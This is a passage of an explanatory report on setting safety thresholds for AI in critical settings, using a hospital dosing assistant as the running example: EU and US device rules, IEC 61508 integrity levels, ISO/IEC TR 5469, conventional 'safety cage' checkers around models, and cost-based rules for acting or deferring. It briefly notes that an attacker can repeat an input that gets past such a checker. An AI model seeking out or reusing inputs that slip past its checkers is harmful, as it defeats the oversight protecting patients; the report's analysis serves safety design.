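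The revision isn't law yet. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, shows that member states broadly welcomed the proposal but had not agreed a common position. Parliament was then aiming to vote on its position in early 2027. A Spanish news report from November 25, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026), gives December as the date of a vote. The two reports could both be right if a committee votes in December and the full Parliament votes in the new year. Parliament and the Council must then agree on one text, and the current Rule 11 applies until they do.

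### The American exemption

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that supports a clinician's decisions from medical device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information such as a patient's records or published guidelines. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the other two conditions, which are that the software gives recommendations to a health professional and that the professional can independently review the basis for them. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the statute as requiring that the maker not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on the recommendations.

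The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it reissued in January. Two of the changes matter for the dosing assistant.

The first concerns single answers. The FDA used to hold that exempt software had to offer a list of options, so an assistant that proposed one dose was a device. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate", as long as the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has neither defined that phrase nor changed its reading of the statute. The agency could reverse its enforcement policy later. Doctors can often defend a range of doses, so a maker couldn't be sure that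 software proposing a single dose qualified.

The second concerns urgency. According to the National Law Review, the earlier guidance treated "time-critical decision making" as a reason to deny the exemption, and the new version drops that criterion. Many decisions in intensive care are urgent, so the assistant could have failed to qualify for the exemption under the old wording for that reason alone.

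Deployment A might now qualify, provided the assistant doesn't analyse the raw signal from a bedside monitor and shows the pharmacist enough to check the dose. The second condition is harder to meet with a language model. The assistant can display the patient's weight, kidney function and a reference dose, and a pharmacist can check the arithmetic, but the assistant's written explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the dose. Deployment C can't qualify, because nobody reviews anything before the pump runs.

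Deployment B would probably qualify along with A, because the pharmacist can review the basis for each dose and the maker doesn't intend anyone to rely primarily on the assistant, although in practice the pharmacist does. So the assistant could need assessment by a notified body in Europe but no FDA review in America, even though the pharmacist would approve doses by reflex in both places.

### Approving updates in advance

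Device regulators have adopted the predetermined change control plan so that makers don't need a new review after every update. The maker and the regulator agree in advance on changes the maker may make later. In the American version, the maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will test and install them, and assesses how they could affect patients. The forum has since taken up the idea, and Al-Faruque reports that the Commission has written it into the European proposal.

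For the dosing assistant, a plan might allow the maker to retrain the model on new patient records every six months. Each new version would first have to pass a test on a fixed set of cases, and the plan would set the passing mark. That mark should include a separate limit on serious errors, since these can increase even when the average score improves.

Such a plan works best when the maker controls the changes. If the assistant runs on another company's general-purpose model, the maker may not know what the next version will contain. It could still agree on tests that any new version must pass, and keep the old version running until one does. But those tests would have to catch problems that nobody had predicted and that the original review may not have covered.

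Connecting the assistant to the pump, however, changes what the software is for, and under N12 the maker has to categorise a product again when its stated purpose changes.

### When actual use differs from intended use

All of these schemes classify software by the purpose its maker states, which gives the maker some control over the result. COCIR warns that under the new Rule 11 a company could write that its product "informs" management while a rival writes that its own "drives" it. The maker of the dosing assistant could describe it as listing dosing options for a pharmacist to consider. That description would move it from category III to category II on N12's table, below the level at which independent review becomes more important, with no change to the code.

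The forum's definitions, in a companion document called N10, partly address this by counting sales and marketing material as evidence of what a maker intends. A company that wrote "options to consider" in the manual and "approve in one click" in its brochure would undermine its own claim. This doesn't help when a maker accurately describes deployment A but the hospital that bought the product gradually shifts to B.

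General chatbots are even harder to classify. Hambrick and colleagues found that they will suggest an antibiotic dose to anyone who asks. But a developer can state that its chatbot isn't for medical use, and under a test of intended purpose the chatbot is then not a medical device, even if many people ask it about their medication. The FDA stresses that software for patients and caregivers stays under its existing policies if it meets the definition of a device, so developers of consumer chatbots can't use the exemption for clinicians' tools. But those policies apply only if the chatbot meets the definition, which depends on what the developer intends.

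Responsibility can also pass to whoever adapts the model. Under N10, anyone who changes a device's intended use and offers it under their own name becomes its manufacturer. A hospital that turned a general-purpose model into a dosing system might therefore take on a manufacturer's duties. This partly addresses the case of a model connected to a pump its developer has never heard of. National law determines whether a hospital that uses the system only on its own wards is offering it.

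The forum knew from the start that advice can turn into decisions. N12 warns that users may become "habituated and over-reliant" and stop questioning wrong outputs, and it lists the user's reliance on the software among the factors that affect patient safety. But these factors can affect the category only if they appear in the maker's description. To catch those that don't, the forum depends on monitoring after the product is on sale. Makers should collect data on how people use the product, and may revise its stated purpose and category in response. In deployment B, the maker would have to notice that approvals were taking two seconds each, then report a finding that could raise its own costs.

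COCIR would drop the distinction between informing and driving and consider instead whether a health professional oversees the output. Software for a critical situation would be class III without oversight and class IIa with it. The association argues that authorities could check whether the professional can reject the output and whether the oversight is "clinically meaningful rather than merely formal", which is the difference between A and B.

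However, the legal text COCIR proposes depends on whether the maker *intends* the output for use with oversight, so deployment B would still qualify for class IIa. B would then be two classes below deployment C, instead of one class below as under the natural reading of the Commission's version, which would make a nominal reviewer more valuable to the maker. COCIR's members would benefit from lower classes. Its argument also fits poorly with N81, which it credits for the idea of oversight. COCIR describes oversight as a way to control risk, but in N81 the forum wants regulators to categorise software before counting any risk controls.

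### A class without an error rate

Classifying a deployment correctly does not give it a performance threshold. Deployment A is in category III with five serious errors a year, and it would still be there with 500. N41 lists the measures a maker can report but sets no minimum for any of them, so whoever reviews the evidence has to decide what is good enough.

This is defensible because the forum insists that regulators weigh a device's benefits against its risks, and the benefits depend on what patients would get otherwise. A pump controller that makes a few serious errors may still be an improvement if nurses adjusting the same drug by hand make more. A single permitted error rate for all category III software would keep some useful products off the market and let in others that do worse than ordinary care.

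The drawback is that two reviewers can accept different numbers of injured patients for the same category, based on the same evidence, and neither has to write down the number they accepted.

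## Turning a tolerable risk into a failure target: functional safety levels

Safety engineers in chemical plants write down how often an accident may happen, then work backwards from that number to how often a protective device may fail. Their general standard, IEC 61508, covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a sensor that switches off an electric motor before it overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but isn't functional safety, because it doesn't respond to an input.

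### From a hazard to a safety function

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard, explains the method in its basic guide (IEC, 2004) using a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Workers lift the cover to clean the blade. Engineers first analyse the hazard to find what would keep the workers safe, and might conclude that the blade must stop within one second once the cover has risen 5 mm. Stopping the blade is then the safety function.

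Next they assess the risk to determine how reliable the safety function must be. This depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and on whether workers lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The required reliability is given as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that each set a maximum failure rate for a safety function. In the guide's example, the safety function needs SIL 2.

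The grade covers everything that has to work for the blade to stop, including the switch, the circuit, the motor and the brake. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, points to a note in the standard that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), manufacturers quote SILs for their components, but whoever builds the plant must still confirm that the whole safety function reaches its level. By the same logic, a language model sold to the hospital could not have a SIL of its own.

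A system that only gives advice can still be safety-related. IEC's examples include decision-support tools whose errors affect safety, and a safety function includes any critical action by a human operator. In deployment A, engineers would therefore assess the dosing assistant and the pharmacist together.

### The four levels

The standard has one scale for safety functions that operate rarely and another for those that operate often or continuously. HSE puts the dividing line at one demand a year. An emergency shutdown valve may wait years for its first demand, so engineers consider the chance that it fails when needed. A car's brakes are in constant use, so engineers count dangerous failures per hour.

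| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Hourly rate as years between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

A value on the boundary between two levels belongs to the lower SIL.

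These numbers are demanding by the standards of AI evaluation. If deployment C relied on the assistant alone to keep doses safe, its five serious errors a year would come to about 0.0006 dangerous failures per hour, which is 57 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

### Working out the level

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously 0.2 times a year, or once every five years, and would burst the vessel if nothing stepped in. The company will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years. (Nobody expects the reactor to last that long. The figure is equivalent to one burst a year among 10,000 such reactors.) An automatic shutdown system is the safety function, and the probability that it fails when needed can be at most

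$$P = \frac{\text{tolerable accidents per year}}{\text{hazards per year}} = \frac{0.0001}{0.2} = 0.0005$$

So the shutdown system may fail once in 2,000 demands, which is SIL 3.

If the company adds an alarm that sounds before the shutdown system has to act, and an operator who misses one alarm in ten, only 0.02 hazards a year reach the shutdown system. Its permitted probability of failure is then 0.0001 / 0.02, or 0.005, so SIL 2 is enough. If the company instead has no operator and tolerates only one burst in 100,000 years, the permitted probability falls to 0.00005, and the shutdown system needs SIL 4.

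Each tenfold reduction in risk moves the requirement by one level, so a company can save a lot of engineering by crediting its operator with some of that reduction. HSE's typical figure for a well-designed system is one missed operator action in ten, and it accepts one in a hundred only where a plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm as a safety instrumented system if a company credits it with more than a tenfold reduction in risk, and the alarm then has to meet the requirements for one. The alarm should also be independent of the shutdown system. If both rely on the same pressure sensor, a stuck sensor disables both, and the company can't multiply their probabilities of failure.

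The credit depends on the operator's actual performance. If the operator misses nine alarms in ten, like an overworked pharmacist approving by reflex, a shutdown system built to the SIL 2 target lets through 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.005, or 0.0009, bursts a year. That is nine times the tolerable rate, even though the target would still be recorded as met. In a presentation from its laboratory, HSE (2016) pointed out that IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, gives little or no help with including human factors in this kind of analysis.

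A fuller calculation includes the chance that an accident hurts somebody. In an exercise answered in *Appendix 5* of *The Safety Critical Systems Handbook*, a site tolerates one death in 100,000 years from a given hazard, and one failure in ten would kill someone, so the site can tolerate one failure in 10,000 years. The process goes wrong 0.05 times a year, so the protection is allowed a failure probability of 0.002, which is SIL 2. When a site has ten sources of risk in the same place, the handbook allots each a tenth of the tolerable death rate, which would raise the requirement here to SIL 3. An infusion pump is likewise only one of many things in intensive care that could kill a patient.

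The results are less exact than they look. If the reactor's engineers had estimated one pressure rise every ten years instead of every five, the target would have been 0.001, just inside SIL 2. Fowler accepts that the risk without protection can be hard to estimate, and the standard allows other ways to set the target.

IEC 61508 also doesn't set the tolerable rate or specify a level for any particular safety function. The reactor's owner has to justify tolerating one burst in 10,000 years on other grounds, for instance by comparison with existing plants. But the owner has to state the figure, so a regulator or a worker can object to it.

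### Protection that works but doesn't protect

A low failure rate isn't enough if the safety function wouldn't do much good even when it worked. Fowler separates the two in a simple equation:

$$\delta R_{\text{act}} = \delta R_{\text{max}} - \delta R_{c} - \delta R_{l}$$

Here $\delta R_{\text{act}}$ is the reduction in risk people actually get, and $\delta R_{\text{max}}$ is the reduction they would get if the function never failed. The term $\delta R_{l}$ is the protection lost when the function doesn't operate, and $\delta R_{c}$ is the new risk created when it operates wrongly.

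A perfectly reliable dose cap on the infusion pump would have a small $\delta R_{\text{max}}$ if it were set at ten times the normal dose, because most harmful doses would fall below it. If the cap activates by mistake and stops a drug that is maintaining a patient's blood pressure, that harm belongs in $\delta R_{c}$. Fowler argues that safety work in rail and air traffic management has in places focused on how reliable the systems are and neglected how much risk they can remove. A hospital that compared caps only by how often they malfunction would make the same mistake.

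### Cars and aircraft

The car industry's version of the standard, ISO 26262, replaces the division with a rating on three scales. For each hazardous event, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be (up to S3, life-threatening or fatal), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (up to E4, high probability), and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid harm (from C1, easy, to C3, difficult or impossible). These ratings give a level from A to D, and an event gets D only if it has the worst rating on all three scales. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one, and events that fall below A need only ordinary quality management.

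A software fault could make a lane-keeping system suddenly steer towards oncoming traffic on an ordinary road. If the system pulls harder than the driver can resist, the event is rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D. If the designers limit the steering force so that almost anyone can hold the wheel straight, controllability for the same fault improves to C1 and the level falls to B. The standard's guide figure for C1 is that at least 99% of drivers can avoid harm.

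Without an attentive driver, the rating goes back to C3 and the level to D. The hospital would make the same kind of change by moving from deployment A to deployment C.

Aviation regulators require each catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which they interpret as occurring about once per billion flight hours or less often. They also require that no single failure be able to cause such a condition.

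### What a level means for software

An engineer can test a thousand relays, measure how often they wear out and stick, and install two in case one does. Software doesn't wear out, but if it contains a mistake, it fails every time the triggering conditions arise, and a second copy fails at the same moment. Engineers call this a systematic failure. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), it has a definite cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it.

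Systematic failures can still look random, because nobody knows when the triggering conditions will next occur. But the failure rate depends on where the software runs. A dosing program that mishandles patients under 20 kg might never fail on an adult ward but fail every day in a children's hospital.

IEC 61508 therefore treats software differently. For hardware, engineers build a reliability model, predict the failure rate and compare it with the target. For software, the level mostly determines how they have to work. SIL 3 requires more rigorous methods for specifying, designing, testing and changing the program than SIL 1 does. The standard assumes that more careful work leaves fewer mistakes. This is reasonable, but a SIL 4 label on a program describes how people built it rather than a measured failure rate, because running it for 100 million hours to count the failures would take far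 too long.

The safety consultant Felix Redmill complains that standards derive the levels in different ways and that none explains the concept satisfactorily. Redmill thinks developers often misunderstand the concept and use it inconsistently as a result.

### Learned models

The methods behind these levels assume that someone wrote down what the program should do and that someone else can check the code against it. With machine learning, the training data largely replaces the specification. According to ISO/IEC, reviewers then can't trace a behaviour back to a particular requirement, and engineers can't test each protection separately, because training cases added to fix one hazard may disrupt the model's behaviour on another. If the maker of the dosing assistant retrained it on more children with kidney failure, the doses it proposes for adults could change as well. ISO/IEC adds that tests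 based on a program's structure lose much of their value, because a neural network's structure doesn't correspond to that of the problem.

A learned model can do harm without any fault in the usual sense if it isn't good enough at the task. Another car standard, ISO 21448, deals with such performance limits. Most mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid its use.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is an attempt to fill the gap. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. It classifies AI by how a safety-related system uses it and by how well existing methods can assure its safety. The usage levels are listed below with invented hospital examples. The level letters are unrelated to deployments A to C.

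| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, which can act on its decisions automatically | A model decides when to stop the pump |
| A2 | Works inside the system but can't make automated decisions | A model diagnoses faults in the pump's sensors |
| B1 | Helps only with development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A coding model helps write the automatic dose cap |
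| B2 | Helps only with development, and the resulting function can't decide automatically | A coding model helps write a warning display |
| C | Isn't part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The assistant proposes doses, which affects how often a separate cap must act |
| D | Can't affect the safety function, because engineers have isolated it | A model drafts shift reports on a separate computer |

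If the hospital relied on the assistant to keep doses safe, deployment C would be at level A1. Deployments A and B would both be at A2, because a pharmacist formally makes each decision. The scheme is no better than N12 for distinguishing an attentive pharmacist from an inattentive one. However, ISO/IEC warns that human supervision sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can add new risks. Its example is a driver who doesn't know about black ice, can't see why the car is driving so carefully, and takes over.

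The other axis has three technology classes. Developers can build and review a Class I component using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but developers can find extra methods that make up for what they lack. For Class III, nobody knows of such methods. One product can contain components from several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while ISO/IEC expects the deep learning model itself to be Class II or III.

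When ISO/IEC published the report, it knew of no sufficient set of methods for Class III at any usage level from A1 to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, because the model can't affect the safety function. D is also the only level at which ISO/IEC allows a model to keep learning while in use.

Whether a large language model is Class II or Class III therefore matters a great deal. The classification depends on whether someone can find methods that show the model has the required properties, and two competent assessors could disagree.

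For Class II, ISO/IEC suggests building the test data from the hazard analysis. Developers check four things:

- whether every dangerous scenario they have identified appears in the data
- whether the data covers the reasonable variations of each scenario
- whether there are enough cases, and varied enough ones, for each
- whether the results stay stable when a case changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

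They may also include rare but disastrous cases more often than those cases occur in practice. For the dosing assistant, that would mean including many patients for whom a small error could be fatal. Like Wu and colleagues, ISO/IEC doesn't generally consider better accuracy enough to ensure safety.

ISO/IEC is preparing a more formal document, TS 22440, with three parts on requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, reports that AI experts and functional safety experts are writing it in a joint working group. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a new project in May 2024. The examples part had reached committee draft by the spring of 2026, and its comment period closed on April 11. ISO (2024) also published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, which includes a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems.

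### Putting the guarantee in a checker

If nobody can show that the model is safe enough, engineers can design the system so that safety doesn't depend on the model. ISO/IEC describes several ways to do this. A monitor can detect a suspicious input or output and hand control to a simpler backup, or several models can vote. Engineers can also put a conventional program between the model and the equipment to keep the model's output within safe limits, an arrangement sometimes called a safety cage.

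In deployment C, a cage would work like this:

1. The assistant proposes an infusion rate.
2. A short conventional program takes the patient's weight, the drug and its concentration, and works out the highest and lowest rates allowed.
3. If the proposal is within the range, the pump uses it. If not, the program substitutes the nearest allowed rate or switches to a backup.

The program might be a few hundred lines long. Engineers can specify it, review every line and build it to whatever SIL the calculation requires, without having to understand how the assistant works internally.

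Limiting each output separately isn't always enough. Blood pressure takes time to respond to a drug, so a series of dose increases that are each acceptable could still push it too high. For systems like this, ISO/IEC points to methods from control theory. Engineers work out in advance which states the system can always recover from, and design it to switch to a conventional controller before the model takes it outside those states.

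With this design, the hospital needs to know how often the assistant proposes a dangerous dose, because the cage's target depends on that rate. An assistant that proposes dangerous doses ten times as often needs a cage that fails a tenth as often per demand. HSE wants engineers to take such failure rates into account even when the system that fails isn't itself safety-related. The hospital could avoid estimating the rate by assuming that the assistant might propose a dangerous dose at any moment and choosing the cage's level from the table's hourly column. For errors the cage can catch, the safety case would then no longer depend on the 99%.

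The cage can't catch every harmful dose, because a range wide enough for the sickest patients will let through doses that could harm frailer ones. If engineers narrow the range to stop those doses, the cage effectively sets the dose and, as ISO/IEC notes, there is little point in having the model.

A cage also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. A reactor can often shut down, and powering off is one of the fallbacks on ISO/IEC's list, but a patient in shock may die if the pump stops. The cage would have to keep the drug flowing at a rate a clinician had approved and call a nurse, so it needs power and a working pump just when something has gone wrong. HSE warns that this kind of active protection depends heavily on utilities such as power and is especially vulnerable to failures that disable several things at once.

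The checker must also be independent of what it checks. Under IEC 61508, if one system carries out several safety functions without enough separation between them, the strictest level required for any of them applies to the whole system. If the checker and the assistant both read the patient's weight from the same record, a typing error there will affect both. A second AI model can act as the checker, but engineers then have to show that the two models don't tend to fail on the same cases. They also can't rely on a model's confidence alone, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, as ISO/IEC notes.

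### Unspecified tasks and missing evidence

The blade guard can be specified in one sentence, and so, more or less, can a dose cap, but good medical advice can't, and no short program can check whether an answer qualifies. ISO/IEC warns that a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because engineers define the safety function from the specification. For a general-purpose model, they wouldn't know which hazards to list and couldn't estimate how often each one arises, so they couldn't do the reactor calculation, which divides by that frequency.

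A hospital can avoid much of this by narrowing the task. If the assistant handles only a known list of drugs for a known kind of patient, clinicians can write down most of the ways a dose could be dangerous. Narrowing works much less well for an agent with a web browser and an open-ended instruction.

There is no agreed way to show that a learned model meets a particular SIL, even for a narrow task. TR 5469 combines usage levels and technology classes, but its table contains no failure rates. The hospital can't reuse the argument for conventional software, because that rests on experience with written specifications and reviewed code. It could measure the failure rate directly, but ISO/IEC says that statistical testing gives no hard upper bound on the error rate. Testing gives only a confidence interval, which depends on how well the test cases resemble real ones. That may be enough to support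 a modest target, but it can't on its own support the rates in SIL 3 and SIL 4, which is the main reason for putting a conventional checker around the model.

### Harms outside the definition

IEC 61508 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. A wrong dose clearly counts. A bank's agent wrongly accusing a customer of money laundering, a false tip to the police, or a leaked medical record may do serious damage without causing harm in this sense.

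IEC notes that engineers can also use the standard for systems that mainly guard against economic losses. A bank could apply the same arithmetic to an agent that can freeze accounts. It would decide how many wrongful freezes it would tolerate in a year, then divide that by the number of times the agent might freeze an account that year. The bank would need its own severity scale, because the standard doesn't provide a way to compare a month without access to savings with a broken wrist.

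Other harms don't fit because they aren't events. A hiring model that always marks down one group of applicants slightly has no single failure for an engineer to count, though over a year it could keep many people from getting a job.

Deliberate attacks pose a different problem, because the reactor calculation assumes that dangerous conditions arise at a steady rate, whether or not the protection is working. An attacker who finds one input that gets past the cage can send it again a minute later, so the failure probability of 0.0005 per demand doesn't apply to the second attempt. IEC's guide leaves precautions against unauthorised people outside the standard's scope, and TR 5469 covers attacks on AI only in part.

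## Calculating the threshold for a given deployment

The reactor calculation divides the number of accidents a company will tolerate by the number of times one could happen. A hospital can do the same for its dosing assistant to get an error rate it can compare with an evaluation score.

### From tolerable harm to an error rate

The assistant handles $N$ cases a year and gets a share $e$ of them wrong, so it makes $N \times e$ errors. A share $s$ of those errors would seriously harm a patient if carried out. The pharmacist catches a share $c$ of the serious errors, and $1 - c$ get through. The expected number of serious harms a year is therefore $N \times e \times s \times (1 - c)$. If the hospital will tolerate at most $T$ of them, the highest acceptable error rate is

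$$e = \frac{T}{N \times s \times (1 - c)}$$

In the running example, $N$ is 10,000 and $s$ is 0.05. Suppose the hospital sets $T$ at one serious harm a year. In deployment C nobody checks the dose, so if every dose were wrong, 500 patients would be seriously harmed. To keep that to one, the assistant can be wrong in at most 1 in 500 cases, or 0.2%. In deployment A the pharmacist catches nine in ten serious errors, so the limit is ten times as high, at 2%.

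| Deployment | Catch rate | Highest acceptable error rate | Serious harms a year from the 1% model | Limit with 100,000 cases | Harms with 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.2% | 5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4% | 2.5 | 0.04% | 25 |
| C | 0 | 0.2% | 5 | 0.02% | 50 |

So the model that scores 99% passes in A but fails in B and C. All three catch rates are invented, and 0.5 is high for a pharmacist who approves by reflex. With a catch rate of 0.1, deployment B's limit would be 0.22%, close to the limit with no pharmacist.

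The hospital can also solve the formula for $c$. With a 1% error rate, the pharmacist has to catch at least 80% of serious errors, which the hospital can check. *READY or Not* recommends reporting this kind of figure, the weakest human review at which a deployment would still meet its target.

If the number of cases grows tenfold and $T$ stays at one, the model fails even in deployment A. But one serious harm in 10,000 cases is the same risk to a patient in a large hospital as in a small one, which is a reason to let $T$ grow with $N$. However, ten hospitals could each approve the assistant for deployment A, each expecting half a serious harm a year, and none would be responsible for the total of five. A regulator or the vendor would have to track the total.

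### What counts as an error

The formula works only if $e$ and $s$ use the same definition of an error, and definitions vary a lot. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical consultations, found that the share of notes with a flagged error went from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A stricter standard adds mostly trivial errors, so $e$ goes up and $s$ comes down, but their product, the rate of serious errors, should stay about the same. The hospital might do better to set its limit on that product directly, at 0.1% of cases in A, 0.02% in B and 0.01% in C. The assistant's rate is 0.05%, which is within the limit for A but not for B or C.

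Published figures for $s$ also need care. In a trial of electronic prescribing for children, *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* reports that about 1% of prescribing errors caused actual harm and only one patient was seriously harmed. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of Indian guidelines, puts significant harm at 2% or more of reported medication errors. Both figures are well below the 8.4% that judges rated potentially severe in the study of medicine administration. But staff had a chance to catch some of these errors before they did damage, so if the hospital used 1% for $s$ and then multiplied by $1 - c$, it would count the pharmacist's checks twice.

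If $s$ were 8.4%, the limits would be about 1.2% in A and 0.12% in C, so the model would still narrowly pass in A.

### The rule for a single case

The error-rate formula approves or rejects a deployment as a whole. Once the assistant is running, it faces a different decision for each patient, which is whether to act on its own answer or leave the matter to somebody else. Let $p$ be the probability that its dose is right, $B$ the gain from giving a right dose and $L$ the loss from giving a wrong one, both compared with not acting. Acting is worthwhile if $pB$ is greater than $(1 - p)L$, which means

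$$p > \frac{L}{L + B}$$

If a wrong dose loses as much as a right one gains, the assistant should act whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong dose loses 99 times what a right one gains, the assistant should act only when its probability of being right is above 99%. At exactly 99%, the gains from 99 right doses cancel the loss from the one wrong dose.

A reviewer lowers this threshold. If the pharmacist catches 90% of wrong doses and a caught error causes no loss, the expected loss from a wrong proposal falls from 99B to 9.9B, and the assistant can propose any dose it is at least 91% sure of. The hospital would then want the same model to abstain more often in deployment C than in A.

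DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a version for systems that can hand a case to a person. The system should act only if $p$ exceeds 1 minus the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs 20 times as much as asking, the threshold is 95%. This is the same rule, with $B$ as the cost of asking, which a right action saves, and $L$ as the extra cost of an error over asking. This version assumes that the person always gets the case right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more general rule, under which the system defers when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Under that rule, even a very uncertain case may not be worth passing to the pharmacist if the pharmacist would also be guessing.

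The rule is older than language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow, working on pattern recognition, showed when a classifier should decline to classify something. In a two-class example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), declining is a fifth as bad as a mistake, so the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Medicine has a similar rule, the treatment threshold, which is the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes it as $1/(1 + B/H)$, or equivalently $H/(H + B)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Pauker and Kassirer later added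 the option of ordering a test first, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor then has two thresholds and tests when the probability falls between them, much as an assistant might ask for another blood sample before proposing a dose.

Most AI benchmarks in effect set $L$ to zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that a model scores best by always guessing if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1 - t)$ points for a mistake. The penalty is 9 points at $t = 0.9$ and 99 points at $t = 0.99$. Ideally the penalty would reflect real harm, but Kalai and colleagues call that impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That is a good reason for the deployer to set the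 penalty. Newer training methods may also help models follow the chosen threshold. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), earlier methods fixed a single risk tolerance during training, while its method teaches a model to follow whatever target the prompt states.

### Why the confidence has to be calibrated

This calculation depends on knowing $p$. A model is calibrated if, among the cases where it reports 99% confidence, it is right 99% of the time. At high stakes, small calibration errors matter a great deal. Suppose $L$ is 99B and the assistant overstates its confidence by two percentage points. It will then act in some cases where the true probability is only 97%, and each of those loses, on average, twice what a correct dose gains.

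Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are exactly right. They suggest a separate threshold for each class, and in a test on images of farmland this gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate they tried. However, they tuned the thresholds on the same data they used for the comparison, which favours the method with more thresholds. Still, a single threshold does assume that the model's confidence is equally trustworthy everywhere, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. If the assistant is well calibrated for adults but overconfident about children on dialysis, a 99% threshold protects only the adults. Many models also cannot detect when a patient is unlike anyone in their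 training data.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating 80% against an actual 78%, but it was 38 points too pessimistic under some conditions and 27 points too optimistic under others. The models also differed in how sure they needed to be before acting. One was as likely to act as to hand over the decision at 53% accuracy. For others, the fitted figure was over 100%, so they would mostly hand over the decision even when certain to be right. A model's size didn't predict how well calibrated it was or how sure it needed to be.

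The models were then told that a mistake cost four times as much as asking, which makes 75% the right threshold. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made the better choice 62% of the time without this information and 64% with it. When it could also reason at length first, it reached 79%. Further training on worked examples brought it to nearly 100%, but in those tests the prompt included the model's probability of being right. Without that probability, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, did the arithmetic correctly, and made the better choice only 48% to 68% of the time at this cost ratio. These models are well behind the current best, but the results suggest that a model can learn the cost-ratio rule quickly while its estimate of $p$ may still be badly off.

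A poorly calibrated confidence score can still be useful if it ranks cases well. *READY or Not* tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. Without human review, GPT-5.4 scored 72.8% and Sonnet 5 scored 72.5%. Under the study's review policy, a person had to review 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 to reach a target of 76%, but only 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

A hospital can therefore choose its cut-off by experiment, without assuming that the model's percentages are accurate. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts grade answers from a pilot, and the method picks the rule that automates the most work while keeping the error rate among released answers under a set limit, which could come from the error-rate formula. The method's guarantee requires enough graded cases and still allows a small, stated chance that the chosen rule exceeds the limit.

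### Who sets the tolerable number

The error-rate formula doesn't determine $T$, and the threshold it gives is proportional to $T$. With $T$ at 10, the model with a 1% error rate would pass in all three deployments, and with $T$ at 0.1 it would fail in all three. A hospital that chose $T$ after seeing the model's score could therefore choose whether the model passed.

Precedents for tolerable risk vary too widely to determine the threshold. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists limits from one in a thousand a year, for the Canadian Dam Association, to one in a million, for the American nuclear regulator. The Netherlands allows existing facilities ten times the risk of new ones. Some of these limits protect an individual and others a population, so they aren't strictly comparable, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a thousandfold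 range.

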